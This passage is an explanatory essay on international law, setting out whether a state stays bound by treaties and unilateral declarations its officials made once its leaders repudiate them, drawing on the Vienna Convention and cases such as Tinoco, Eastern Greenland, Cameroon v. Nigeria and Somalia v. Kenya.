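# Whether a state is bound by commitments its officials made when its leadership later repudiates them

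## What does it mean for a state, rather than a government, to be bound?

International law places obligations on states, but a state can make promises only through people, such as presidents, ministers, ambassadors and conference delegates. A state's leadership repudiates a promise when it declares that it does not accept, or will no longer honour, what one of these people promised in the state's name. The legal effect of a repudiation depends on who made the promise, what kind of promise it was and how the leadership tries to get out of it. Most of the relevant rules come from the law of treaties, and a smaller body of rules covers one-sided declarations. These rules apply to any subject on which governments deal with one another, including borders, warships and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

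In June 2018, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Charlevoix, Canada. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told reporters that all seven had come together to sign a joint declaration, according to MPR News' *Trump throws G-7 into disarray with tweets after he leaves* (2018). President Donald Trump, by then flying to Singapore, tweeted that he had "instructed our U.S. Reps not to endorse the Communique" (Trump, *Tweets of June 9, 2018*, 2018). He cited Trudeau's remarks at a news conference and Canada's tariffs. DW's *France blasts 'fits of anger' after Trump's G7 turnaround* (2018) reports that Trump had signed the text himself only hours before.

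The tweet probably did not release the United States from any legal obligation, because the communiqué probably created none; summit communiqués of this kind are ordinarily statements of shared policy. But suppose an envoy with written authority from her government signs a treaty that, by its terms, takes effect on signature, and the next day her president posts the same words that Trump posted. The state would then have a legal obligation, and the post would not change it.

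### The state stays when the government goes

A government is the group of people who run a state at a given moment. They act in the name of the state, which is the legal person that owes the obligation. The standard authority for this is the Tinoco arbitration, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to seize power. He held an election, which he won by some 61,000 votes to 259, brought in a new constitution and governed until August 1919. Costa Rica then returned to its old constitution, and in 1920 the restored government passed a Law of Nullities. The law voided the contracts that Tinoco's executive had made with private persons and the high-denomination banknotes his government had issued. A British bank stood to lose the 998,000 colones it held in those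 notes, and a British oil company stood to lose its exploration concession. Great Britain took up their claims.

Costa Rica answered that Tinoco's government had violated the constitution of 1871, so its acts could create no legal obligation. The sole arbitrator, William H. Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, disagreed. Taft considered whether Tinoco had really controlled the country without a rival government, and found that he had for about two years. He regarded the lawfulness of Tinoco's rise to power as a question for Costa Ricans. Taft relied on the jurist John Bassett Moore, who had written that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". Moore's examples included the French kings Louis XVIII and Louis Philippe, who compensated foreigners for losses that Napoleon's government had caused.

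The award is limited as a precedent because it concerned a bank debt and an oil concession, not a promise between governments. Britain's claim for the bank also failed on its facts. The case digest in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988) describes the banking transactions as "full of irregularities". Taft also quoted another jurist, Edwin Borchard, who conceded that some Latin American states had annulled the acts of usurpers once the old government was back, although foreign governments generally insisted that such acts still bound the state. Even so, the award's reasoning also applies to promises between governments. If a state is bound by the acts of a man who took power by coup, it is hard to see how it could escape the promises of a lawfully elected former leader, and harder still to see how it could escape those of a current leader who has changed his mind.

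Holding a state to its promises after a change of government protects those who deal with it. A foreign government cannot investigate the constitutional standing of everyone it deals with, and if promises lapsed at each change of government, no promise that ran past the next election would be worth much. The new government would suffer too, since it will want others to believe its own promises. The rule is still open to a democratic objection, because voters may have removed a government over what it promised abroad and yet remain bound by the promise. Their new government can use whatever lawful exit the commitment allows.

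### Agreements must be kept

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, sets out the modern form of the rule for treaties. Many of its provisions also bind states that have not joined it, because they restate custom, unwritten law that binds states even without a treaty. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a short guide to the convention, makes the same point.

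Under article 26, every treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. Internal law includes constitutions, statutes, court rulings and presidential decrees, whether they existed when the state made the promise or came later. Costa Rica relied on internal law in both its arguments, that the old constitution forbade Tinoco's acts and that a new statute cancelled them. Article 27 has one exception, article 46, which concerns consent given in breach of a state's own rules on who may conclude treaties.

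Article 26 applies only to treaties "in force", which matters to a leader looking for a way out because it leaves open whether a treaty exists in the first place. At the conference that negotiated the Convention, Congo (Brazzaville) proposed to address part of that question in the rule by limiting it to treaties "regularly concluded". According to the record of the United Nations' *Twenty-ninth meeting* (1968), one objection was that the amendment would cast doubt on every treaty from the outset, even though it also presumed good faith. The final text of article 26 omits the phrase. A state that wants to contest how a treaty came about has to rely on some other provision, and cannot simply suspend performance on the ground that something was irregular.

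### How words come to bind

The most familiar way for a state to become bound is by treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title, so a "memorandum" or a "joint statement" may qualify. Each state must also consent to be bound, which means accepting the treaty as law for itself. Under some treaties a signature is enough, while others require a later, separate act of ratification. A leader who disowns a signature before ratification is in a much stronger position than one who does so afterwards. Oral agreements fall outside the Convention, but article 3 preserves whatever legal force they have.

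A state can also bind itself through a unilateral declaration, a statement that creates a legal obligation without a treaty or a promise in return. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a public declaration that shows a will to be bound may create an obligation, and the states concerned are then entitled to require the declaring state to respect it. The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law; its texts carry weight with courts but do not bind states by themselves. In the leading example, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that France was bound by its 1974 statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

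Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear representation only if another state has legitimately relied on it to its own detriment. Costa Rica argued that Britain could not base claims on the acts of Tinoco's government after refusing to recognise it. Taft, the arbitrator, rejected this argument because Costa Rica had not changed its position in reliance on the British refusal.

Finally, a state can be bound by the decisions of an institution it has joined. UN members, for example, have agreed in advance to carry out certain Security Council decisions, so a member may owe a duty under a decision its delegate did not vote for.

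These routes are less distinct in practice than in theory. The Commission noted that it is often hard to tell whether a state's obligation comes from the intention it expressed or from the expectations its conduct raised in others, and that even silence can sometimes bind a state.

A political commitment differs from all of them because it is a promise between states that they mean to keep but do not intend to be legally binding. The G7 declaration was most likely one. Breaking such a promise can have consequences, since other governments may protest, withdraw favours of their own or refuse the next deal, but they cannot claim that the promise itself gave them a legal right to performance. Neither the label nor the speaker's rank settles whether a commitment is legally binding. In two 1986 cases, one between Nicaragua and the United States and the other between Burkina Faso and Mali, the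 ICJ examined statements that one side presented as commitments and found nothing from which to infer "that any legal undertaking was intended to exist".

### One sentence, three claims

A leader who repudiates a promise rarely says on which legal ground. There are three to choose from, and they lead to different places.

The leader may mean that the official had no authority to make the commitment. Under article 8 of the Vienna Convention, if someone who was not authorized to represent the state takes a step towards concluding a treaty, that act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. The relevant evidence will be the official's position, her documents, and how the two governments had dealt with her before.

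The leadership may instead claim that the official's words were never a legal commitment. It then accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that she could have bound the state, but denies that she did. The evidence for this claim is the text and the circumstances in which she spoke or signed.

Finally, the leader may be withdrawing the commitment now. This concedes that the state was bound at least until the withdrawal, so anything it did before then contrary to the promise may have been a breach. Whether the withdrawal is effective depends on the rules for withdrawing. Under the Commission's principles, for example, a state cannot arbitrarily revoke a unilateral declaration that has created an obligation.

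A leader's wording can reveal little about which legal claim he is making. On the night of 4 August 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in a video that Israel had not agreed to a US-backed plan for Gaza. He had met the plan's sponsors the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Netanyahu says Israel did not agree to US-backed Gaza plan* (2026). On its own, "Israel did not agree" could mean that whoever said yes had no power to say it for Israel. It could also deny that a commitment ever existed, either because Israel's response fell short of a legal yes or because nobody said yes at all. Politicians also use such sentences loosely, so it could mean that Israel had agreed but no longer did. Only the facts behind the statement can show which of these claims is available to Israel.

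Leaders may also claim both that an official made no commitment and that he had no authority to make one. After General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's ruling council, met Netanyahu in Uganda in early 2020, Netanyahu announced that the two had agreed to work towards normal relations. Sudan's cabinet denied this within days. TRT World's *Sudan made no promises to 'normalising ties' with Israel* reports that the cabinet's spokesman said Burhan had given no commitment and that relations with Israel lay beyond the transitional government's mandate. If Burhan gave no commitment, the meeting did not bind Sudan. If he did give one, the mandate is a matter of internal law, so it helps Sudan only to the extent that international law lets such a limit defeat an official's apparent authority.

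In August 2023 China asserted that Manila had "repeatedly promised to tow away" the BRP Sierra Madre, a warship grounded on a disputed shoal, as Gita-Carlos (2023) reported in *PBBM* for the Philippine state news agency. The alleged promise was 24 years old, according to *Pact on Ayungin rescinded, if there's any*, and so came from an earlier government. Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said he was not aware of any such agreement, then added, as quoted by gCaptain, "if there does exist such an agreement, I rescind that agreement now". The careful "if" lets him withdraw from an agreement without admitting that there was one. But if China ever proved a binding promise, Marcos could no longer rely on his denial and would have to argue that a president can end an international obligation by announcing it on video. It would not help him that a predecessor made the promise, because the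 Philippines is still the same state.

### Being bound and being made to comply

A state can be bound even if no court can hear the dispute. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a case between two states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. They can consent for a single dispute, in advance through a treaty clause, or by a general declaration under article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. Such a declaration applies only in relation to states that have accepted the same obligation, as the ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains. The United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that have made one, well under half of the UN's members. Many of these declarations contain exceptions. In its declaration, reproduced in the Verdragenbank, the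 Dutch government's treaty database, Canada reserves the right to add to or amend its exceptions at any time, with effect from the moment it notifies the UN.

The Tinoco dispute reached Taft only because Costa Rica agreed to arbitration in a 1922 treaty, which its congress approved on the understanding that the country kept all its defences. Without that consent, Britain would have had the same legal claims but could have brought them only to Costa Rica's courts or its foreign ministry.

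A judgment also does not guarantee that a state will comply. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed it reparations, which the United States never paid. The United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction while the case was pending, but this came too late to stop the case and did not cancel the debt.

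## Whose words can bind a state, and can its leader later deny their authority?

A leader who disowns a commitment often begins by claiming that the official who made it exceeded her authority or acted without instructions. International courts judge such claims mainly by what the other government could see at the time, and give much less weight to limits placed on the official by her country's constitution or her superiors.

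### Who can make a treaty for a state

A treaty is usually made in two steps. The negotiators adopt the text, which means settling its final wording, and each state then decides whether to consent to be bound by it. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention sets out who may represent a state at each step, and it authorizes more people to adopt a text than to consent to be bound by it.

The head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister can, by virtue of their office, represent the state "for the purpose of performing all acts relating to the conclusion of a treaty" without showing written authorization. If a foreign minister signs a treaty that takes effect on signature, the state is bound, and the prime minister cannot undo that by saying he was not consulted.

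An ambassador's automatic authority is narrower. France's ambassador in Nairobi may adopt the text of a treaty between France and Kenya, but her post alone does not entitle her to consent to it for France. A state's accredited delegates to a conference or an international organisation may likewise adopt a text there but not consent to it, so a delegate can vote for the final wording of a convention that her state never joins.

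Anyone else needs full powers, a document in which the state authorises a named person to negotiate, adopt or sign a treaty for it. Ambassadors and delegates also need one to consent to a treaty. The states concerned can dispense with the document, and their practice or the circumstances may show that they meant to. If two transport ministries have for years concluded air-service agreements signed by their deputy ministers, neither can easily object that the latest deputy minister had no full powers. The objection carries weight when there is neither a document nor such a practice. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea counted the lack of both against an alleged boundary agreement between Bangladesh and Myanmar.

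### Ministers outside the three offices

A state can also bind itself by a unilateral declaration, which requires no adopted text and usually involves no full powers (the document authorising someone to act for the state). Principle 4 of the International Law Commission's guiding principles says that a declaration binds the state only if the speaker had the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have that power. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral assurance by its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen. Other representatives may also have that power if the state has authorised them to bind it in their own field.

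The Commission took this last part of the principle from the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* (2006) judgment, in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) brought against Rwanda. The DRC relied partly on article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets one party take another to the Court. Rwanda had joined the convention in 1975 with a reservation stating that it did not accept article IX. To use the article, the DRC had to show that the reservation was invalid or that Rwanda had withdrawn it. As evidence of withdrawal, the DRC cited a decree and a speech.

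In February 1995 Rwanda's president adopted a decree withdrawing all of the country's reservations to international instruments, which the prime minister countersigned and the official journal published. Rwanda said that the decree had lapsed under Rwandan law because parliament had not approved it. The Court did not need to settle that point. A president has ample authority to withdraw a reservation, but the Court held that a withdrawal takes effect only when the other parties receive notice of it. The decree was addressed to Rwanda itself, and nobody had shown that Rwanda notified the other parties.

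An 1856 arbitration between Portugal and the United Kingdom, which the Commission's special rapporteur quotes in *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2006), made a similar distinction. Under the decision, George Croft, a British subject, would have had a valid claim if Portugal had promised Britain that it would help him obtain satisfaction. But Portugal had only issued an order to its own authorities, so Britain could claim nothing when constitutional obstacles stopped them from carrying it out.

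In March 2005, Rwanda's justice minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda later argued before the International Court of Justice that a justice minister cannot bind the state, because only a foreign minister or a head of government has automatic authority to do so. The Court rejected this argument. It observed that states increasingly authorise other representatives to bind them in specific fields, and that this may be true of ministers with technical portfolios "and even of certain officials". Human rights fell within a justice minister's field, and she had said that she spoke on behalf of the Rwandan people, so her post alone did not rule out that she could bind Rwanda.

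Even so, her statement did not bind Rwanda. A declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are clear and specific, and hers were not. She did not mention the Genocide Convention or article IX. The instruments she had listed dealt with subjects as varied as women's rights, corruption, weapons of mass destruction and the environment, so it was unclear which reservations she meant. The word "shortly" set no deadline. She was also presenting Rwanda's general policy on human rights, and a precise legal undertaking would be unlikely in that setting. The Court concluded that she had at most declared a very general intention.

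Rwanda won on the content of the speech, so the Court did not have to decide whether the minister had authority to bind the state. It said only that such a minister "may" do so in certain circumstances, and it gave no test for when a state has authorised her. The authority of a technology minister who makes a promise at an AI summit is just as uncertain. Her government cannot dismiss the promise merely because she is not the foreign minister, but a state that wants to rely on it will probably have to show that she had authority to make it.

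### When the official had no authority

A leader is right to deny an official's authority if the official held none of the three offices and had no full powers, and nothing in the two states' past dealings suggested that she could act without full powers. Under article 8, her act then has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

A state can formally confirm an act done without its authority. In 1951 a delegate at Stresa, in Italy, signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he apparently had authority only from Norway. The convention required ratification, and Sweden's later ratification made up for the missing authority. A state can also confirm by its conduct, for instance by demanding that the other side perform its half of the bargain. A leader who wants to use article 8 to escape a deal's obligations therefore has to give up its benefits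 too.

This defence fits an envoy who had no authority at all. It is of little use when the commitment came from a foreign minister or an envoy with full powers, because both appeared to outsiders to have authority to represent the state. The leader must then argue that the official had authority but exceeded it, which the Convention makes much harder to establish.

### Private instructions

Suppose a government gives its envoy full powers to sign a treaty but privately tells her to sign only if the other side accepts inspections. The other side refuses, and she signs anyway. Under article 47, her government cannot use the private instruction to invalidate its consent unless it had notified the other negotiating states of the restriction before she gave that consent.

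A government may recall or dismiss an envoy who exceeded a secret instruction, but it has still consented to the treaty. Otherwise, a state could escape any treaty it came to regret by producing a secret instruction, and its partners could not check whether the instruction was genuine. A government can make a limit on its envoy's authority count by telling the other states about it.

### Constitutional limits

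A leader may instead argue that the official broke the state's own law on who may conclude treaties. As an exception to the general rule that internal law does not excuse a state from its treaties, article 46 allows this argument only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of internal law of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would have been "objectively evident" to any state acting normally and in good faith.

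The drafters had reason to be strict about claims that a treaty was invalid on constitutional grounds. As Rodríguez Cedeño recounts, the Commission noted in 1966 that states had sometimes made such claims, but it found no example in which the other side had accepted one. In three incidents, including one over Luxembourg's admission to the League of Nations and another over Argentina's membership, the League also seemed to treat consent as valid when the official who gave it had appeared to have authority but later turned out to have lacked it under the state's constitution.

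Cameroon v. Nigeria is the leading modern case on article 46. On 1 June 1975 President Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon and General Yakubu Gowon, Nigeria's head of state, signed a declaration in the Cameroonian town of Maroua that extended the maritime boundary between their countries. Gowon lost power in a coup less than two months later. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council, which had to approve such acts under the Nigerian constitution of the time, had never ratified it. It said that Cameroon, as a neighbouring state, should have known this.

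Nigeria also pointed to a letter from August 1974, in which Gowon told Ahidjo that the views of a joint boundary commission would be subject to the agreement of the two governments. Nigeria read this as notice that Gowon could not settle the boundary on his own.

The Court held that states may choose to be bound by signature alone, and that the Maroua Declaration took effect when the two men signed it, without needing ratification. On article 46, it accepted that a rule about who may sign treaties is of fundamental importance, so Nigeria met that condition. But Nigeria did not meet the other condition, that the violation be manifest. The Court said that a limit on a head of state's power to conclude treaties is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, especially since a head of state represents the state by virtue of the office. It added that states have no general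 duty to keep track of constitutional developments in other countries.

The letter did not help Nigeria's case either. Gowon had written in it that he and Ahidjo could re-examine the matter and reach an acceptable decision. It also concerned a different meeting, months before Maroua. The International Court of Justice (2002) found that the letter was not a specific warning to Cameroon that Nigeria would not be bound by its head of state's commitments, and held the declaration binding. Nigeria's conduct also counted against it. In July 1975 the two states had corrected an error in the declaration, which made sense only if they regarded it as valid, and Nigeria did not claim to have contested it before 1977.

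Lawyers had long disagreed about how articles 7 and 46 fit together. An article from the 1990s, *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes this as the most notorious unanswered basic question about article 7. In Cameroon v. Nigeria, the Court based its reasoning mainly on article 7. If the person who signs holds one of the three offices, the other state can generally rely on that.

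The Court's approach can look bad for constitutional government. A limit on a ruler's power to give away territory matters most when the ruler ignores it, which is when this approach makes the limit least likely to work abroad. The assumption that Cameroon's diplomats knew nothing about how Nigeria was governed is also somewhat artificial, since they had been negotiating with this large neighbour for years.

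On the other hand, Nigeria could easily have published the limit or warned Cameroon, while Cameroon would have had to interpret Nigeria's constitution at its own risk. Even a country's own judges can find that difficult. In 1992 Guatemala's Constitutional Court had to decide whether President Jorge Serrano could recognise Belize, which Guatemala had long claimed, although the constitution required a popular vote on any "final agreement" about the territory. The majority held that recognition was not a final agreement. Rodríguez Cedeño records that the president of the court and two other judges dissented. It was hardly evident to Belize whether Serrano had exceeded his powers, since Guatemala's most senior constitutional judges disagreed about it.

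Some states can still invoke Article 46. The Court's words "at least" suggest that publicity is necessary but may not be sufficient, and the Court has not said what else a state would need. A state would have the strongest case if its constitutional rule was clear and well known and it had expressly warned the other side about the rule during the negotiations. A leader who first mentions the rule after the signature would usually have little chance of success.

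The defence is weaker still for unilateral declarations. Constitutions usually say who may conclude treaties, but few say anything about declarations, so it is hard to identify the rule that the speaker broke. Rodríguez Cedeño had proposed that a state could invalidate a declaration if it conflicted with a fundamental norm of domestic law. Some of the Commission's members objected that this could put domestic law above international commitments. The principles the Commission adopted in 2006 do not include this ground for invalidity.

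### Silence after the signature

Under article 45, a state loses the right to rely on article 46 or 47 if, once it knows the facts, it agrees that the treaty is valid or behaves as though it were. A new government therefore risks losing that right if it keeps performing an agreement for several years while it considers whether its predecessor had the power to make it.

Somalia v. Kenya shows that a late objection achieves little. In April 2009 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding in which each agreed not to object to the other's submissions to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a UN expert body that considers how far a coastal state's seabed rights extend. Kenya's foreign minister signed for Kenya. The minister for national planning and international cooperation, who was not Somalia's head of state, head of government or foreign minister, signed for Somalia.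 Somalia's transitional parliament rejected the memorandum within months.

The Somali authorities recognised the memorandum at first. They called it "non-actionable" in October 2009 but did not call it "void" until February 2014, according to Chan (2018), in *The ICJ's Judgement in Somalia v. Kenya and its Implications*. In 2014, Somalia took Kenya to court over their maritime boundary. Kenya replied that the memorandum committed both states to settling the boundary by negotiation instead. Somalia denied that the memorandum was binding. According to Chan, it argued that its parliament had not ratified the text and that it was "not customary for Somalia" to let a minister sign binding bilateral agreements.

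In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum between the two countries was a valid treaty. Neither country was a party to the Vienna Convention, so the Court applied the corresponding rules of custom. Somalia's prime minister had given the planning minister full powers in writing the day before the minister signed. The memorandum stated that the minister was duly authorised and that it would enter into force upon signature, and it did not mention parliament. The Court saw no reason to suppose that Kenya knew Somali law might require more. It also noted that Kenya had registered the memorandum with the UN as a treaty, and that Somalia did not protest for almost five years.

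A faster protest would probably not have helped Somalia. Prompt disavowal preserves an objection that a state already has, and Somalia's was weak from the day its minister signed with the prime minister's authority. If the minister had signed without full powers, the timing could have been decisive, because a protest in the first weeks would have shown that Somalia was not confirming his act, while years of acceptance could have amounted to confirmation. The wording of a protest also matters. Calling a document "non-actionable" signals that others should not act on it, but does not make clear whether the state considers it invalid and, if so, why.

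Somalia did not need the objection. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the Court rejected Kenya's argument that the memorandum obliged the two countries to settle the boundary out of court, and the case went ahead. Rwanda had been in a similar position in 2006, when its argument about the minister's post failed but it won because of what she had said. A state that wants to escape a commitment often has a better chance if it disputes what the words commit it to, rather than the speaker's authority.

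### Void at home, unchallenged abroad

A state's own courts may annul a commitment made by one of its officials, as happened in Colombia. On 22 November 1952 its foreign minister, Juan Uribe Holguín, sent Venezuela's ambassador in Bogotá a note declaring that Colombia did not oppose Venezuela's sovereignty over Los Monjes, a group of islets off the Guajira Peninsula. The ambassador replied the same day that his government fully agreed.

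Colombia's constitution required Congress to approve boundary treaties, and Congress had never approved the note. Rodríguez Cedeño (2005), in *Eighth report on unilateral acts of States*, describes the resulting litigation. In 1971 a petitioner asked the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, to annul the note. The Council declined, holding that only an international court could judge such an act. Other petitioners sought annulment again in 1985. This time the foreign ministry intervened, arguing that the note was an international legal act beyond the reach of domestic law. The Council annulled it anyway in the early 1990s.

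After the annulment, Colombia's government never told Venezuela that the note was invalid. The International Law Commission cites the episode as a case in which an official lacked authority at home but the state did not challenge the commitment abroad. The Commission found only one other case in its study in which the speaker's authority was in doubt. In 1988 the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank, although some thought the constitution did not allow him to. Later domestic acts confirmed his decision.

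Los Monjes is weaker evidence than it first appears because no international court ruled on the note, and a government may choose not to challenge a commitment for non-legal reasons. Rodríguez Cedeño himself says only that the Colombian government's attitude could reflect acceptance of the note. The note also recited a history, going back to 1856, of Colombia failing to contest Venezuela's claims. Venezuela could have relied on that history without the note.

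The episode shows that a domestic annulment and an international repudiation are separate acts. The Council of State could remove the note from Colombian law, but it did not conduct Colombia's foreign relations. A later president who wanted to rely on the annulment against Venezuela would have had to explain why Colombia's foreign minister could not speak for the country, and why its governments had said nothing for some four decades.

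### Unauthorised wrongs are a different matter

Lack of authority is almost no defence in the law of state responsibility. Under article 7 of the articles on the subject that the International Law Commission (2007) adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. This rule is unrelated to article 7 of the Vienna Convention.

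The Commission's main illustration is the Caire case. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire. When they failed, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible for the killing even if the officers had acted outside their competence, because they had used their status as officers and the means that came with it. Officials of any rank, including mayors and police officers, can make a state responsible in this way.

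Whether an official can commit a state is a separate question from whether the state is responsible for that official's conduct. The International Law Commission says the rules on who may commit a state "have nothing to do with attribution for the purposes of State responsibility". Mexico was responsible for a killing that nobody authorised, but it does not follow that a state is bound by a treaty that a junior official signed without permission.

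The difference makes sense because a treaty partner can protect itself in a way that Caire could not. Caire had no choice about dealing with the two officers, and asking for their credentials would not have protected him. Spain argued in 1898 that states should be responsible even for unauthorized acts, because outsiders usually cannot prove whether an official was acting on orders and states could otherwise escape responsibility. A government negotiating a treaty can avoid that problem by asking for the envoy's full powers, or written authority, before it signs, and it can walk away if the envoy has none.

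If an official takes a bribe to conclude an agreement, the law of state responsibility determines whether the state is responsible for the corrupt conduct, and the law of treaties determines whether the agreement is valid. Both bodies of law also apply once a valid commitment exists, because any official can then put the state in breach of it. A border guard cannot sign a treaty on free passage, but if his state has joined one, he can put the state in breach by turning a traveller away.

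## When does a promise bind a state without any treaty?

A leader who cannot deny an official's authority may still deny that the official's words created a legal obligation. If both states signed a document, the dispute is over whether it is a treaty. But sometimes there is no signed document, only one state's announcement of what it would or would not do. A court then has to decide from the announcement and its circumstances whether the state bound itself.

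Few government announcements create legal obligations. A government that says it will open an embassy next year, for example, can change its mind without breaching a duty to any other state. The test for identifying binding declarations leaves judges considerable discretion.

### The test

The International Law Commission based its 2006 guiding principles largely on court judgments. Under Principle 1, whether a commitment binds a state depends mainly on whether the state showed the will to be bound. The obligation is based on good faith, so others may rely on a commitment that a state makes publicly.

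Under Principle 3, courts consider the content of the declaration, the circumstances in which the state made it and the reactions of other states, not what the leader privately had in mind. A leader's claim years later that nobody meant to be bound is therefore weak evidence, especially as he has an obvious reason to make it.

Principle 1 refers to declarations "publicly made", because a government that commits itself publicly probably means it. Yet the Commission accepts that a private conversation or a diplomatic note can also bind a state if the matter concerns only the two governments involved. Under principle 6, a state may address its declaration to one or more states, the whole international community or another body, such as an international organisation. In practice, the state must have spoken either publicly or to a specific addressee.

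Under Principle 5, a promise can take any form, including speech. A leader therefore cannot repudiate a predecessor's promise just because it was not in writing, although the other state will have to prove what the predecessor said.

Principle 7 requires clear and specific terms, which the Rwandan justice minister's speech lacked. It also requires a court to choose the narrower reading if the scope of an obligation is in doubt. Suppose a state promises to stop fishing "in the northern waters" and its neighbour thinks this includes a disputed bay. If the text and the circumstances leave that unclear, the promise does not cover the bay. The rule is fair to a state that has given up some of its freedom and may have received nothing in return. The Commission advises particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee.

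### Ihlen's answer to Denmark

The oldest of the leading cases, the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), arose from two short conversations in Christiania (now Oslo). In July 1919 the Paris Peace Conference was about to consider who should have Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that Norway wanted. On 14 July Denmark's envoy told Nils Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister, that Denmark had no reason to oppose Norway's wishes on Spitsbergen. He added that Denmark wanted all interested powers to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland, and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties. Ihlen replied that his government would look into the question.

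Eight days later he gave the envoy his answer. According to his own note of the meeting, he said that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". The envoy's report to Copenhagen was slightly more explicit: Denmark's plans for sovereignty over all of Greenland would meet with no difficulties from Norway. (The International Law Commission's commentary has the conversation taking place between Denmark's foreign minister and Norway's ambassador in Copenhagen, but the judgment reproduces Ihlen's notes.)

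Denmark asked for written confirmation in January 1921. Norway would give it only if Norwegians could keep hunting and fishing on Greenland's east coast. Denmark refused, decided to rely on Ihlen's spoken assurance, and in May 1921 issued a decree placing the whole island under its administration. That July Arnold Ræstad, by then Norway's foreign minister, told the Danish envoy that Norway had not recognised any extension of Danish sovereignty that would shut out Norwegian hunters. On 10 July 1931 Norway proclaimed its own sovereignty over a long stretch of the east coast, and Denmark took Norway to court two days later.

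Norway argued that Ihlen had exceeded his powers under the Norwegian constitution and that his statement was only oral. The Court did not discuss the constitution in its reasoning on the declaration. It considered it "beyond all dispute" that a foreign minister binds his country when he replies on his government's behalf to a foreign envoy's request on a matter within his field. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti wrote in *Opinion dissidente de M. Anzilotti* that if Norwegian law required someone's approval, Ihlen should have obtained it before he answered, and whether he did was no concern of Denmark's. Anzilotti also knew of no rule that such an agreement had to be in writing. Both governments accepted that Ihlen had spoken and broadly what he had said, so neither had to prove it.

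Norway's more substantial argument was that Ihlen would have refused if the Danish envoy had told him Denmark's full plans for Greenland. Denmark ran Greenland as a closed country under a state trading monopoly, and the envoy had not mentioned that it meant to extend this regime to the whole island. The Court found it hard to believe that Norway could not have foreseen the extension. The United States had received a similar request in 1915, which did not mention the monopoly either, and had understood at once what it would involve. The monopoly also dated from the eighteenth century, when Norway and Denmark shared a king.

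The Court also refused to read the words "in the settlement of this question" as a condition that would release Norway if no settlement followed. It called the promise "unconditional and definitive". According to the Danish envoy, Ihlen said in November 1919 that it was a pleasure for Norway to recognise Danish sovereignty over Greenland, which suggests that he too understood the promise this way.

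The Court rejected Denmark's argument that Ihlen's words recognised an existing Danish sovereignty, because Ihlen had spoken of the future and Denmark had still asked for recognition in 1921. He had promised only that Norway would not contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland. But that promise was enough to bar Norway from occupying any part of the island, because occupation would contest that sovereignty.

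Norway would have lost even if Ihlen had said nothing. The Court had already found that Denmark held a valid title to the whole of Greenland, and said this was enough to make the occupation unlawful. It also found that Norway had accepted Danish sovereignty in the settlement after the two countries' union ended in 1814, and again in later treaties. Although the passage on Ihlen is an additional ground for the decision, later courts and the International Law Commission have relied on it as authority that a foreign minister can bind the state.

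### A one-sided promise or half of a bargain

Lawyers still disagree about whether Ihlen's declaration was unilateral. Rodríguez Cedeño, the Commission's special rapporteur, reports that the Permanent Court treated it as a unilateral act, but that several scholars, including Lord McNair, regard it as an informal agreement. The judgment is less definite than his summary. The Court saw signs that Denmark had linked its attitude on Spitsbergen to Norway's on Greenland, and said that such a link would have created a two-sided engagement. It then held that Norway was bound even if nobody had proved the link.

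Anzilotti thought Denmark and Norway had reached an agreement without exchanging concessions. Denmark had already given Norway an unofficial assurance about Spitsbergen in April 1919, so it offered nothing new in July. Its envoy had used the July conversation to make a similar request, and Norway had agreed. Anzilotti was one of the two judges who dissented from the result, but he agreed with the majority that the promise was valid and that the occupation broke it.

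The classification affects what a later government can argue. In Anzilotti's view, Norway agreed in the expectation of a future settlement in which it could still press the interests of its hunters and fishermen. If Denmark had refused to discuss those interests, Norway could have declared itself released. It could not do so because the two countries had negotiated, and a 1924 convention largely met Norway's wishes. In the majority's view, the promise had no such condition, and Norway was wrong to try to attach reservations to it in 1921.

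A leader who wants to escape a promise may prefer to call it part of a bargain, particularly if the other state has not kept its side. The state that received the promise may also prefer that description, because an exchange of commitments is good evidence that both sides were serious, and courts are more suspicious of promises that a state gave for nothing.

### France's last atmospheric tests

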